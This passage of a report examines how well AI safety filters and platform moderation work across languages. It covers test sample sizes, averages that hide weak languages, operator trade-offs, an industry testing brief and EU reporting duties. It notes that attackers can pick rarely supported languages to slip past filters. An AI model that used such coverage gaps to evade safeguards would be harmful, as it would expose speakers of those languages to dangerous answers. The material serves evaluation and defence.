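| 20 languages in five forms | 30,000 |
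| The same, for each of ten kinds of harm | 300,000 |
| Every pair of the 20 languages mixed together, in one form | 57,000 |

Even 30,000 items aren't quite enough to claim that all 100 combinations of language and form meet the standard. If every combination had a true miss rate just above 1%, about five would still show no misses by chance. To be 95% confident about all 100 at once, the operator would need about 760 items for each, or 76,000 in total. Measuring false alarms would require additional, harmless items.

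A statistical model like the one Zhang and colleagues used for refusals could reduce these numbers by using results in some languages to predict results in others. But this would require assuming that the untested languages follow the same pattern, which is what the operator wants to find out.

Many developers publish an average instead, which can hide a weak language. If a filter misses 2% of harmful messages in 19 languages and 60% in the twentieth, its average miss rate is 4.9%. If the operator weights languages by traffic and the twentieth accounts for 0.5% of it, the average is only 2.3%. HaloGuard 2.0's average hid its weakness in Hindi in the same way, on a smaller scale, and the combined refusal figures that AI laboratories publish could also hide a weak language.

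### What to do with an input the filter doesn't cover

An operator who recognises that a message is outside the filter's coverage has several options. The table applies them to 10,000 messages in the poorly covered language, 100 of them harmful. The slower check is hypothetical. It catches 90% of the harmful messages that the filter passed and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones.

| Choice | Harmful messages answered in full | Harmless messages refused | Harmless messages delayed or limited |
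|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the filter | 55 | 198 | 0 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Send what passes to a slower check | about 6 | 392 | 9,702 |
| Limit what the model may do | 0 | 198 | 9,702 |

Trusting the filter inconveniences speakers the least but also protects them the least, for example from harmful answers about self-harm. Blocking every message in the language denies the service to people who speak no other. It stops 55 more harmful messages than the filter does, but it also refuses 9,702 more harmless ones, or about 176 for each additional harmful message stopped.

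A slower check delays everyone who writes in the language. If a person spends 30 seconds checking each message, 10,000 messages take about 83 hours. That person has to read the language, and its speakers lose privacy that English speakers keep. A larger model is cheaper than a human reviewer but may not be better than a smaller model. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the smaller one when UbuntuGuard's policies and conversations were both in African languages.

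An operator can reduce the harm from messages the filter misses by limiting what the model can do. In a language the filter handles badly, the operator could switch off tools, such as running code, or send all messages to a weaker model, much as Anthropic does with flagged biology questions. These limits would have to apply to every subject, because the filter can't reliably recognise dangerous subjects in that language. But weaker models often handle less common languages worse, so speakers could get an assistant that is less capable and also understands them less well.

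The best choice depends on how much harm a single miss could do. Refusing thousands of harmless messages would be hard to justify for a filter that blocks insults. If the filter blocks help with biological weapons, 55 full answers may be far too many, and limiting the model seems fairer than refusing all messages in a language.

### How reliably can an operator recognise uncovered inputs?

All of these options except trusting the filter require the operator to notice that an input is of a kind the filter was not tested on. Modality is easy to detect, because software can tell a recording from a text message by its format. Many encodings also look odd enough to detect.

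The language of an input is harder to detect. According to Checkstep's *User languages and the Digital Services Act*, a blog post from a company that advises platforms on moderation, automatic detection is difficult for short messages and closely related languages. "Schmuck", for example, could be the German word for jewellery or an insult from Yiddish.

When uncovered languages are rare, many of the messages that even an accurate detector labels as uncovered can be in covered languages. Suppose 1% of messages are in uncovered languages, and a detector recognises 95% of them but also mislabels 2% of all other messages. Of 10,000 messages, it labels 293 as uncovered, and only 95 of those labels are correct. An operator who blocked every message with that label would block about two messages in covered languages for each one in an uncovered language.

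Even if an operator identifies an input's language correctly, they can't be sure the filter will work on it. Qwen3Guard did badly in African languages despite its long list of supported languages, and its accuracy varied widely between dialects that a language detector would presumably all label as English.

The filter's uncertainty can help, as in the review rule of Hassan and Hossain's Bangla filter, but only if the filter is uncertain about unfamiliar text. If it labels a harmful message safe with high confidence, the operator gets no warning.

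### What the industry has said it will test

The most detailed guidance comes from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, says that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English.

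Since nobody can test every language fully, the brief suggests three tiers. Developers would fully test high-priority languages, chosen by factors such as number of speakers, variety of scripts and the presence of likely attackers. They would give further languages basic coverage and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. Tests of deliberate evasion should cover more languages than ordinary tests, because an attacker can choose a language that few customers use.

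The brief also asks developers to report results by language, dialect or script, and kind of harm, instead of giving one overall score. They should check automated judges separately in each language. They should also test the model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers around it, or both.

For severe risks, the brief says a test should measure how much the model adds to what a person could already do, not just whether it refuses. That depends on what the person can find by searching the web in the same language, and it can also depend on the country. An answer that seems low-risk in one country may be a real help in another where controls on biological materials are weak.

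These tests are hard to build. The people who write and grade them need both fluency in the language and expertise in a field such as chemistry. Export controls can restrict who may see the questions, and each additional translator or translation service could leak dangerous details.

The brief doesn't say how many items a test needs or what miss rate is acceptable, so two developers could follow it and make claims of very different strength. It also calls for results by language but mentions only methods and aggregate results in its proposals for public disclosure, which leaves a conflict over what to publish. A public list of the weakest languages would help attackers, but speakers of those languages couldn't learn from an aggregate how well the filter protects them.

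Leading AI companies had already made a broader promise in February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI among those that made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two commitments, both voluntary, as publishing anonymised information about how people use AI and strengthening testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South.

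According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, the commitments leave companies free to choose their tools and evaluation methods. A company could presumably meet the language commitment by testing how well its model answers questions in Hindi, without measuring what its safety classifiers miss.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the language commitment but call for tests by independent groups and regular publication of detailed results. They also cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. To make a well-supported claim about those languages, a company would have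 to build new tests.

### A legal duty to report accuracy by language

Article 42(2)(c) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires them to report accuracy, precision and recall.

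The regulation also covers mixed content. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the violation is in the audio, as English if it is in the subtitles, and towards both if the audio and subtitles break the rules equally. A violation that appears only in the images doesn't count towards any language.

The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports from eight large platforms. The table shows each platform's overall figures and how the platform broke them down.

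| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 languages |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | by country |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | by country |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 | by country |
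| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | none |

Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying elsewhere that it reported by country. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't for some kinds. Country is a poor substitute for language, since Belgium, for example, has three official languages.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety, as YouTube's figures show. If YouTube calculated all three figures on the same content, about 1.1% of that content broke the rules, and a filter that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy, 98.9%. YouTube's low recall describes automated decisions, and people may have removed some of the content that the filter missed. Platforms choose how to calculate these figures, so X's recall of 0.99 and Facebook's 0.52 may not measure the same thing.

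Overall figures can also hide differences between kinds of harm. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the previous six months, counts 23.8 million removals of posts and other unpaid content in the EU. Almost half were spam, and automated systems made 99% of the spam removals. They made only 15% of the removals for bullying and harassment, where the wording matters much more. A recall figure that combined both categories could look good mainly because spam is easy to catch.

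Outsiders can't easily check the figures for each language. Platforms also send individual moderation decisions to a public EU database, but *Trading nuance for scale* notes that the law doesn't require them to record the language of the content. The reporting duty covers only the EU's 24 official languages, so a platform can comply without publishing anything about Arabic, Turkish or Swahili, which many people in the EU speak. Article 42 doesn't impose this duty on a company whose chatbot is too small or too different to count as one of these platforms or search engines, even for German or French.
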